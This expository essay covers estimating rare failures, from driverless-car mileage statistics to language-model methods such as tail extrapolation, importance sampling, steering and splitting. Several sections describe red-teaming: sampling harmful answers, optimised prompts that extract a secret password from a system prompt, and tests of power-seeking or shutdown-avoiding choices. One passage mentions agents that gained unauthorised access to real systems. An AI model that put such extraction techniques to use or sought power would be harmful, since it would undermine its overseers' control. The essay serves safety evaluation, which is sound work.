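Governments have counted road deaths for decades, which provides a clear human benchmark for driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, treats each mile as an episode. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a driverless car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

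That calculation assumes a car that kills nobody during the test. If the car's death rate is λ and the human rate is λ₀, showing that the car is better takes about

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ))² miles.

The value 1.645 keeps the risk of wrongly declaring the car better at 5%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For a car with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, n is about 11 billion miles. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so detecting an improvement in their rates takes far fewer miles, as Kalra and Paddock's results show.

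| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than humans', if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than humans' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries. They also warned that the benchmark changes over time. The US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles in the 19 years to 2013, so a car that only matched the earlier rate would have fallen short by 2013.

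### What the driverless miles support

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars collected this evidence in public service, after release. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published differences and percentages. The intervals are standard for rare events and are calculated as if the human crash rate were known exactly.

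| Outcome of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo does not compare deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. By a rough calculation, the upper limit is 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles if none of the three crashes in the last row was fatal, and 2.9 if all three were. Neither is below the national rate of 1.09 deaths that Kalra and Paddock used, although a proper comparison would use the same city streets. Waymo (2026) reported a total of just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, 11 billion miles would take about 55 years. A growing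 fleet would get there sooner, and showing an improvement much larger than 20% would take far fewer miles.

A longer record without failures sets a tighter limit on the failure rate, as Waymo's results for single cities show. Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance in Los Angeles, so the rule of three gives an upper limit for the cars' rate of 30% of the human rate. In Austin, where human drivers would have had 3.6, the limit is 84%. In Atlanta, where they would have had only 1.9, the record is still compatible with a rate 58% higher than the human one.

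Errors in the benchmark could affect this comparison more than chance. People don't report every minor crash, so Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

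Researchers outside the company found a similar pattern in a smaller record. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US organisation funded by insurers. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The 68% figure is based on 64 crashes and has an interval of about 59% to 75%. In Austin, the cars' crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

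Driverless cars could crash less often than human drivers overall and still have more crashes of one type. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, found no significant increase in any of 11 crash types over 56.7 million miles. For the rarest types, however, there may have been too few crashes to detect a difference.

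There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes, including serious ones, than the average human driver on ordinary streets in these cities. That evidence does not extend to deaths, to freeways, which the comparison excludes, or to snow, which rarely falls in these cities. Waymo also pools data from all its software releases, so the figures describe their average performance rather than that of the latest version. No similar claim is possible for Waymo's competitors because, as IIHS points out, no other company publishes its driverless mileage.

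### Starting with evidence about the design

The rule of three uses only the number of trips without a failure, but engineers usually know more than that. They may have simulated thousands of trips past open stairwells, or fitted a sensor that cuts the motor when the floor drops away. Waymo, for instance, reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its system in place of each driver. In simulation, the system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

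Bayesian statistics can include such evidence in a prior, a probability distribution over p from before the test. The result depends heavily on the prior. If the prior treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after 10,000 clean trips the chance that the next 10,000 will be clean is only about 50%. That prior is far too pessimistic for most machines, since it gives a robot that fails on nine trips in ten the same weight as one that almost never fails. But a more favourable prior is hard to justify in detail.

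*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks the engineers for only part of a prior. They state a probability θ that p is no higher than some small value ε. Suppose they want to claim that p is at most b, a less demanding value than ε. The method then assumes the least favourable case that fits what they stated. In that case, a good robot has p exactly equal to ε, and a bad one has p only just above b, because such a robot is the bad one most likely to pass the test. After n clean trips, the probability that the claim is true is at least

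θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

Suppose b is 1 in 10,000 and ε is 1 in a million. Without a prior, the rule of three requires 30,000 clean trips for 95% confidence. If the engineers start out 80% sure that the robot is good, about 16,000 clean trips raise the probability of the claim to 95%. They need about 7,500 if they start out 90% sure, almost 30,000 if they start at 50%, and about 44,000 if they start at 20%.

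*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, is by a researcher who re-analysed Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues. It argues that using prior confidence is more realistic, since nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions. It adds that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

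### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

For the most demanding targets, that dependence is nearly total. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that requirements for critical software often exceed what anyone can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later recalled that the discussions behind the paper began with requirements for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years.

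A good prior barely helps when the target failure probability is this low. Suppose the engineers are 80% sure that their robot never fails, and they want to be 95% sure that p is at most one in a billion. Under the conservative formula, they still need about 1.6 billion clean trips. After 10,000 clean trips, their confidence would rise from 80% to only 80.0002%. Anyone who is 95% sure after a test of practical length must therefore have been almost as sure before it. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that engineers can validate higher reliability by combining different kinds of evidence, but not enough to solve the problem.

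Combining two safeguards does not reliably get round this, because testing them separately cannot show that their failures are independent. The engineers could test the robot's stair sensor and a gate at the top of the stairs until each had a failure rate below 1 in 30,000. If the two fail independently, both will fail together less than once in 900 million trips. But if a power cut disables both, the true rate is at least the rate of power cuts.

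According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but recognises that it is very difficult to show ultra-high reliability this way.

Developers therefore often rely on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo makes this case for a new software version before release, then uses the miles driven afterwards to check the process that produced it. This partly addresses the problem of updates, because miles driven by older versions, though weak evidence about a new version, are evidence about whether Waymo's approval process has let dangerous versions through. They support the next release only if it resembles the earlier ones.

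A safety case for a language-model agent has less evidence to draw on. Developers replace models within months, and test prompts are often related to one another or recognisable as tests. Prior evidence is also harder to find, because nobody can yet read a network's policy from its weights the way an engineer checks a circuit. The most convincing design evidence may be a restriction that holds whatever the policy does. A locked stairwell door stops a robot from going down the stairs, and denying an agent permission to delete a company's backups is a similar restriction. However, the agents that gained unauthorised access to real systems in 2026 show that software restrictions can be easier to get round than a locked door.

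## Estimating failures too rare to observe

The delivery robot's engineers could record how close each trip came to a fall, instead of only counting falls. They could then measure how quickly near misses become rarer as they get closer to a fall, and extrapolate to estimate how often the robot falls. Methods that use near misses can need far fewer trips than the rule of three does, but each adds an assumption that may be wrong.

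### Measuring how close a model came

Language models have a natural measure of closeness to failure. A model usually chooses each token at random, using probabilities it calculates for its whole vocabulary, so it can refuse a request many times and then comply. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the *elicitation probability* of a query as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A single answer shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time, whereas the elicitation probability distinguishes a query that produces it once in a hundred answers from one that produces it once in a billion. For the robot, the equivalent is the share of runs that would end in a fall if the engineers repeated the same trip many times in a simulator, with different random events each time.

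Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how much harmful behaviour a test can miss if it samples only one answer per request. They tested five models trained to be safe on 313 harmful requests, without using any tricks to get round refusals. The table gives the percentage of requests that led to a harmful answer.

| Model | Single most likely answer | At least one of 10,000 sampled answers |
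|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Researchers can measure an elicitation probability by sampling many answers and counting the harmful ones, but this takes a great many samples when the probability is small. For one particular answer, they can instead multiply the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. This takes a single pass through the network, but it leaves out other wordings of the same harmful content.

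### Extending the tail

Elicitation probabilities vary from query to query, and most of the risk often comes from the few highest. In a test of n queries, the highest is roughly the value that one query in n exceeds. Developers who expect N queries in deployment need the value that one in N exceeds, which the test is too small to contain. Jones and colleagues forecast it as follows, using natural logarithms:

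1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A higher p gives a higher score.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate the *survival* S(ψ), the share of all queries that score higher. For the i-th highest of n scores, the estimate is i/n.
3. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log S(ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Set S to 1/N and solve for the score, which gives Q(N) = −(log N + b)/a.
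5. Convert the result back to a probability, p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

(The original paper prints the formula in step 4 with the opposite sign for b, but the line in step 3 leads to the version here.)

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one query in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in a thousand. The line through these two points has a = −3.32 and b = −13.3. If the line is extended, −log p halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

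| Share of queries | −log p | Score ψ | Elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.5 | −1.24 | 0.03 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7 | −0.55 | 0.18 |

Developers who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 test queries would almost certainly find no failures. But the forecast is that 100,000 queries would include one for which nearly a fifth of sampled answers would be failures.

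The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The highest values from many distributions approach one of three forms as the sample grows. In one of these, the Gumbel form, log-survival becomes a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues expected this form by analogy with how regularly a language model's loss falls during training, then checked it against data. A straight line is not guaranteed, because maxima from a normal distribution also approach the Gumbel form, yet the log-survival of a normal distribution keeps curving, however high the score.

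Many small probabilities can also add up to a large risk. If users send one query each and the i-th has elicitation probability p_i, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_N).

If each of 100,000 queries independently has a one in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. The same fitted line can provide the individual failure probabilities, p_i, for this calculation.

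### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For several Claude models, they then measured the probability p that each query would elicit a specific harmful answer. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared this method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to −log p for every query in the sample, not just the ten with the highest p.

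The straight-line forecasts had an average error of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4, or a factor of about 250, for the log-normal fit. Of the straight-line forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten. They were too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Errors this large are more tolerable here than in most forecasts because the probabilities span many orders of magnitude and the alternative is often a test that records no failures.

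The forecasts were much more accurate when the behaviour was less rare. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key piece of the dangerous information. The forecasts were off by an average factor of about 1.5. The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts, the instructions developers use to set up a model for a task, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the log-normal fit. Developers most need a forecast when no test prompt has made the bad choice more likely than not, and in those cases the average error rose to 0.14, against 0.18 for the log-normal fit.

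The deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times larger than the test, but real ones can be millions of times larger. The test and deployment queries also came from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model, and that users may put it to new uses.

### When the test misses a kind of input

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out where this method's errors come from. One source is noise in the ten highest scores, which makes the forecast too high on average even if the true tail is perfectly straight. This bias grows with the ratio of N to n. If the line in the worked example were exactly right, forecasts of the worst of 100,000 queries from a test of 1,000 would average p = 0.40, while the actual worst would average about 0.23 (both averaged on the ψ scale).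 This error is in the safer direction, and it fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only about a third of their forecasts were too low.

Curvature also causes error, making the forecast too high if high scores become rare faster than a straight line implies and too low if they become rare more slowly.

The most dangerous error arises when the test contains no examples of a rare kind of input that is much riskier than the rest. Let ε be the share of such inputs. The chance that they are absent from the test but present in deployment is

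(1 − ε)^n × [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

Suppose one trip in 100,000 passes an open stairwell. There is then about a 90% chance that a record of 10,000 trips contains no such trip but a million trips in use contain at least one. The engineers could measure how close the robot came to trolleys and walls on every recorded trip and fit a perfect line, but the line would describe only collisions with trolleys and walls, and the ten highest scores would contain no information about the stairs.

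Schwarzer and Niekum reproduced this error with a language model whose instructions contained a one-word password and an order never to reveal it. Most of their test prompts were moderately clever attempts to extract the password, but a few were far more effective strings found by an optimisation program. In one illustration, the test contained only the moderately clever prompts, and the line predicted that the worst prompt in deployment would extract the password 35% of the time, when it actually did so 93% of the time.

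They then tried to change the model so that the forecasts would be right. Their *forecastability loss* is

Σ w_j × (forecast_j − actual_j)²,

where the sum covers the highest scores in a simulated deployment and w_j weights the different deployment sizes. Because the scores depend on the model's weights, ordinary training can reduce this loss. A model can become predictable by failing everywhere, however, and early versions of the training often had this effect. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked any adjustment that would make the model riskier on a given input.

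In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, forecastability training reduced the squared error of the forecast about sixtyfold. Training the model directly not to reveal passwords reduced it less than twentyfold. Both made the worst prompt almost harmless, but forecastability training changed the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations less than a hundredth as much as direct training did. With 8 billion parameters, the forecast improved only about 1.4-fold, partly because the forecasts for the untrained model were already better. In a second experiment, with an agent crossing small grids full of traps, forecastability training and direct training improved the forecast about equally.

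The passwords in the final test were new to the model, but its training data included a few prompts of the dangerous kind for every training password. Such training can therefore protect a forecast against a kind of input that is missing from a small test, provided that somebody already knows about that kind of input.

### Importance sampling

Extrapolation requires an elicitation probability for each test query, which can be too small to measure by sampling the system directly. *Importance sampling* instead samples from a system altered to make the failure more common, then corrects the estimate for the alteration.

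Suppose the robot falls when, and only when, it makes a sharp left turn beside the stairs, which it does on one pass in 10,000. The engineers simulate an altered policy that makes this turn on one pass in ten, so about 100 of 1,000 simulated passes end in a fall. They weight each fall by its probability under the real policy divided by its probability under the altered one, here 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. The weighted count is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 passes gives the true rate, 0.0001. The standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Counting real falls would take about a million passes to reach the same precision. The same kind of ratio corrected for the change in the share of night trips, but here the engineers choose the new distribution.

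For a language model and a query c, the estimate from k sampled answers x_1 to x_k is

(1/k) Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i | c) / q(x_i | c),

where p is the real model, q is the altered one, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Angell and colleagues made q by steering the real model. They found the direction by subtracting the average internal activity on safe examples from the average on unsafe ones. Too little steering produces few harmful answers, but too much produces answers that the real model would hardly ever give, whose weights are close to zero. They therefore searched for the best strength on a small share of the queries, and brought q closer to p by blending the two models or by switching to the real one after the first few tokens.

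The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. Some estimates were far smaller, down to five in a trillion for one query, and 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to confirm or refute an estimate that small.

The altered model must be able to produce every failure that the real one can. If the robot can also fall by reversing into the stairwell, but never reverses under the altered model, the estimate omits those falls and the results don't show that they are missing. Blending in the real model formally meets this condition, because every real failure then has some chance of appearing. But a failure that remains rare in the blend will usually be absent from a sample of 500.

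An accurate estimate for one query also reveals little about the risk of similar ones. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in eight million, but for one rewording it was 28%. Importance sampling therefore works best in combination with a forecast across queries. The researchers used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and did so accurately. But they split the set at random, so most requests had rewordings in both parts, which made this an easier test than predicting the risk of entirely new requests.

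### Reversing a fine-tune

Developers often want to know whether fine-tuning has made a particular failure rarer. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses as its main example a model fine-tuned to compare secret passcodes in a way that always takes the same time. The failure is an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand samples typically contain no failures before or after the fine-tuning, so they can't show whether it helped.

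ALE makes the failure common by running the fine-tuning backwards. It samples each token with a probability proportional to

p_before × (p_before / p_after)^α,

where p_before and p_after are the token's probabilities before and after fine-tuning. Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model and α = 0 gives the original. Higher values go beyond the original, away from the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning cut a token's probability from 1% to 0.1%, each further step multiplies that token's weight by ten.

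At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers (12%) contained the failure. ALE uses only the token probabilities of those 124 answers to estimate how quickly the failure rate falls as α decreases, then extends the trend to α = −1. If the rate fell by a factor of five with each unit decrease in α, for instance, it would be about 1.7 in 100,000 at α = −1. The same batch also yields an importance-sampling estimate.

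Reichherzer and colleagues report that 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct measurement. The method estimated rates as low as one in 100,000 from about 1,000 labelled answers, whereas direct measurement can require hundreds of thousands. Importance sampling was more accurate when the model had to write one short expression, because the failure had only one form. When the model had to write whole functions, failures took several forms, and the altered model did not always produce them all. Importance sampling was then sometimes far off, as the condition on the altered model would predict, while extending the trend avoided the largest errors. The researchers observed a straight trend in their data, but nothing guarantees that the trend is straight.

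### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* leaves the system as it is and breaks one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. For a score s that rises as failure approaches, and levels L_1 to L_K where L_K is the failure itself,

P(failure) = P(s ≥ L_1) × P(s ≥ L_2 | s ≥ L_1) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1)).

For the robot, the levels could be coming within 3 metres of the stairs, then 2 metres, 1 metre, 50 centimetres and 20 centimetres, and finally going over the edge. The engineers simulate 1,000 runs and discard those that never come within 3 metres. They copy the rest until there are 1,000 again, then continue each copy with fresh random events to find out how many reach 2 metres. They repeat this for each remaining level. If one run in ten gets through at each of the six levels, the estimate is 0.1^6, or one in a million, from only 6,000 runs. At best, its standard error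 is about a quarter of the estimate, and direct counting would need almost 20 million runs to match that. In practice the error is larger, because copies of the same run resemble one another.

Splitting needs a measure of partial progress towards the failure, which is hard to define for text because changing one word can change a model's answer completely. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) therefore applies splitting to a model's internal activity. The paper addresses a problem that Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton formalised as *low-probability estimation*, which is to find how often random inputs make a given token the model's most likely next one. The token stands in for a harmful output. The score is the margin by which the token leads or trails its strongest competitor, and each level brings a population of activity patterns closer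 to the point where the token becomes the most likely.

Running about four billion random inputs through three small transformers gave the true token probabilities, and the tests used tokens with probabilities from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the token, so it gave an estimate of zero. Another of Wu and Hilton's methods divides the internal activity for each input into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 1,000 inputs into a million combinations. It treats the two parts as independent when they may not be, and its estimates tended to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting had less bias, but its errors varied more from token to token. Some of its estimates were far too low because the simplified model of typical activity it samples from fits poorly in places.

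### How to score an estimate

Which of these methods is best depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Squared error is useless for this comparison, because an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-million event costs only one in a trillion. The logarithmic error is infinite for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses for a true probability q and an estimate p,

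∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + c)^(−α) dt,

where a tiny constant c keeps the loss finite at zero. (This α has nothing to do with the one in ALE.) Whatever the value of α, an honest estimate has the lowest expected loss. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs about as much as one ten times too high. At α = 2, it costs nearly five times as much.

With α = 1.5, splitting was the best method in two of the three models and tied for best in the third. With α = 2, the method that pairs parts of the activity did best, because its estimates were usually too high. This less accurate method may therefore be the better choice for a catastrophe, where missing a risk is far worse than raising a false alarm.

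### Splitting text as the model writes it

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of splitting to text generation. The method starts many answers to the same prompt, pauses them at intervals, and groups them by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It then copies answers in the small groups where the event seems likely and drops some from the large groups where it seems unlikely, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

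Suppose there are 100 half-written answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them are turning hostile. The method might continue 50 copies of those two, which split their total weight of 0.02 equally, and 50 of the other 98, which split the remaining 0.98. If five of the hostile copies and none of the others end in a threat, the estimated probability of a threat is 5 × 0.02/50, or 0.2%.

Liu and colleagues group the answers using the model's internal activity, so they don't have to train or steer a second model. They prove that the estimate is right on average however they group the answers, and that poor grouping only makes it noisier. But an estimate that is right on average can still be zero almost every time, if it is very high on rare occasions.

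### What each method has to assume

| Method | What it requires | Likely error if the requirement fails |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from the highest scores | Test queries like those in deployment, and a straight tail | Too low if the test lacks a dangerous kind of query |
| Importance sampling | An altered model that readily produces every form of the failure | Too low, usually without warning |
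| Reversing a fine-tune | Both versions of the model, and a steady trend between them | Too high or too low, depending on how the trend bends |
| Splitting internal activity | An accurate model of typical activity | Often far too low for some outputs |
| Weighted ensemble | Early signs of which answers will fail | Right on average, but usually too low |

Extrapolation and splitting internal activity account for differences between inputs, so their estimates also cover untested inputs if these come from the same distribution. Importance sampling, ALE and weighted ensembles account for chance in the answers to a particular query. Every method except extrapolation needs access to the model's internals or token probabilities, which outside evaluators of commercial models often lack. All five are easier to apply to a language model than to a robot, since restarting a half-written answer takes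 almost no computation. Restarting a robot from 20 centimetres above the stairs requires a simulator, and any error in the simulated physics carries over into the estimate.

### Failures nobody has defined

All these methods start with a rule for recognising the failure, whether it is a key word, a program that checks code or a second model acting as judge, so they cannot estimate the rate of a failure that nobody has thought of. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) makes choosing a quantity to measure the first stage of its framework, followed by estimating how often that quantity takes extreme values and then studying the extreme cases.

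Sampling methods can help people notice failures they didn't anticipate. Dorman and colleagues sampled texts with extreme values of chosen quantities, including the probability of the text, which requires no idea of what a failure looks like. They gave each text x a sampling probability proportional to e^(−λφ(x)) p(x), where p(x) is the model's probability of x, φ is the chosen quantity and λ sets the strength of the preference for extreme values. To draw these texts, their program repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result. A person could read the texts and find something unexpected. But improbable text is often odd without being harmful, and a harmful answer can be ordinary prose.

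Another method is amplification, which exaggerates the difference between two versions of a model. Reichherzer and colleagues cite earlier work in which this revealed suppressed behaviour. Reading the amplified model's answers could reveal a side effect of fine-tuning that nobody had planned to test for, but only if the side effect lies in the direction of that difference.

An advantage of weighted ensembles is that researchers can reuse them when someone recognises a new kind of failure. Liu and colleagues point out that applying the new definition to the answers already sampled still gives an unbiased estimate, though it may be noisy because the method selected which answers to continue based on the old definition. Likewise, if the robot's engineers kept full recordings of their simulated trips, they could later search them for blocked fire exits. They would have to rerun the simulations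 if they had kept only each trip's distance from the stairs.

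## Learning from catastrophes that almost never happen

Suppose the delivery robot can save time by taking a shortcut past the open stairwell. If a delivered parcel is worth 1, the time saved is worth 0.02 per trip. But once in 100,000 trips the robot knocks someone down the stairs, and the engineers rate that harm at 10,000. The expected harm from falls is therefore 0.1 per trip, so the shortcut produces a net loss of 0.08 per trip.

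A record of 10,000 trips by the short cut has about a 90% chance of containing no fall, in which case the short cut appears to gain 0.02 per trip. Most of the other records contain exactly one fall, which makes the short cut appear to lose 0.98 per trip. No record of this size gives an estimate near the true value. If 100 companies each trained a robot on their own 10,000 trips, about 90 of the robots would learn to take the short cut. If each of those robots then made another 10,000 trips, they would cause about nine falls in total.

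Raising the penalty for a fall doesn't help when the record contains no falls. By the rule of three, the engineers would need about 300,000 trips to have a 95% chance of recording at least one.

Common cases can still outweigh a single recorded fall. Developers often limit the size of individual rewards to keep training stable. The original version of DQN for Atari games, for example, replaced every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1. Under that rule, the short cut would gain 200 in total and lose 1 in a record with one fall.

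### Dangers forgotten once avoided

A system can also learn to avoid a danger and later forget it. DQN trains on a memory of recent steps, typically the last million, and discards older ones. A million steps is about 1,700 of the robot's trips, so if falls happen once in 100,000 trips, the chance that the memory contains a fall is less than 2%. Once the robot keeps away from the stairs, its new trips provide no evidence about them. Training on other situations still changes the same weights, and the robot may begin to favour the stairs again.

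Zachary Lipton and colleagues described this cycle in 2016 and proposed a remedy called *intrinsic fear*. They trained a second network to predict the probability F(s′) that a catastrophe would soon follow from a situation s′, using separate stores of dangerous and safe situations. They then subtracted a penalty from the value that DQN learns to predict for each action:

reward + γ × (best estimated value from s′) − λF(s′),

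where γ discounts later rewards and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 10, a predicted danger of 0.3 subtracts 3 points, far more than the 0.02 that the short cut gains.

Ordinary DQN agents kept returning to catastrophic states on toy problems, while agents with intrinsic fear solved the problems and also did better on three Atari games. However, the second network learned from catastrophes that the agents had caused, which is harmless in a game but dangerous beside a real stairwell.

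### Why a single example may be worth memorising

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman argued that a model may need to memorise some examples to perform well. By his definition, a model memorises an example if it gets it right only when the example is in its training data. Engineers often treat memorisation as a fault, because a policy that only replays its record is useless on new trips.

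Suppose 1,000 rare kinds of obstacle each appear on one trip in 10,000, and together account for 10% of trips. In a record of 10,000 trips, about 368 of these kinds will appear exactly once, and those 368 will appear on about 3.7% of future trips. The record will also contain freak events and labelling errors that never recur. A learner often can't tell which of its one-off examples belong to kinds that will recur.

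Feldman argues that memorising a freak event is a mistake that does little harm, because nothing like it happens again, while ignoring a kind of event that recurs can cause an error every time it returns. A learner that does not memorise could therefore fail on up to 3.7% of the robot's future trips. In 2020, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang supported this argument by showing that removing memorised images from training sets lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number of images at random.

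This is a reason to be cautious about compressing networks, since compression may discard what a network learned from its only fall. But the argument is about average accuracy, and it does not help with the roughly 368 kinds of obstacle that never appeared. Also, memorising one fall prevents the next only if the network represents the two situations as similar.

### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

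Another remedy is to train the system to minimise *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction α of episodes. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, trace its use to quantitative finance, where investors apply it to the worst returns on a portfolio.

CVaR can reverse the earlier choice between policies A and B. Policy A missed 2% of parcels but caused no falls, while policy B missed 0.5% and caused one fall per 100,000 trips. The losses are again 1 for a missed parcel and 1,000 for a fall.

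| Trips counted | Average loss, policy A | Average loss, policy B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| Worst 2% | 1 | 0.75 |
| Worst 1% | 1 | 1.5 |
| Worst 0.1% | 1 | 11 |

Policy B is better on the ordinary average and on the worst 2% of trips, but policy A is better on the worst 1%. Choosing α therefore means judging how much to sacrifice for safety. These figures assume that the engineers know how often B causes falls. In a typical record of 10,000 trips without a fall, B's average loss over the worst 1% would be only 0.5, and it would look safer than A. Lowering α also makes the estimate noisier, because the worst 0.1% of that record is only ten trips.

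*Group-robust training* divides the record into known groups and minimises the average loss on whichever group is doing worst. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues tested it in 2019 on bird pictures in which 95% of waterbirds appeared against water and 95% of landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird against land. Ordinary training reached about 97% accuracy overall but only 60% on the worst group. Group-robust training raised accuracy on the worst group to about 85% and barely lowered overall accuracy.

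It did so only with added limits on how closely the network fitted its training data. Without them, a large network can fit every group perfectly, leaving no loss to reduce in any group. The method also needs someone to identify the groups in advance. The regret-based methods that reduced goal misgeneralisation relax that requirement by searching for environments where a policy does badly.

### Searching for failures on purpose

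Waiting for 100 falls on real stairs would take about ten million trips and injure 100 people, which would be unacceptable. Developers can instead search for failures in a simulator, or in text that no user will see.

A search for failures has little to guide it when nearly every attempt succeeds. Jonathan Uesato and colleagues dealt with this in 2018 by learning from weaker versions of the same agent. Half-trained agents fail often, so the researchers used those failures to train a network that predicts which starting situations are dangerous. They then tested the finished agent in the situations with the highest predicted risk. In simulated driving and simulated humanoid control, this found failures in minutes or hours instead of days. The search can miss a failure that appears only in the finished agent, such as one that depends on driving faster than earlier versions could.

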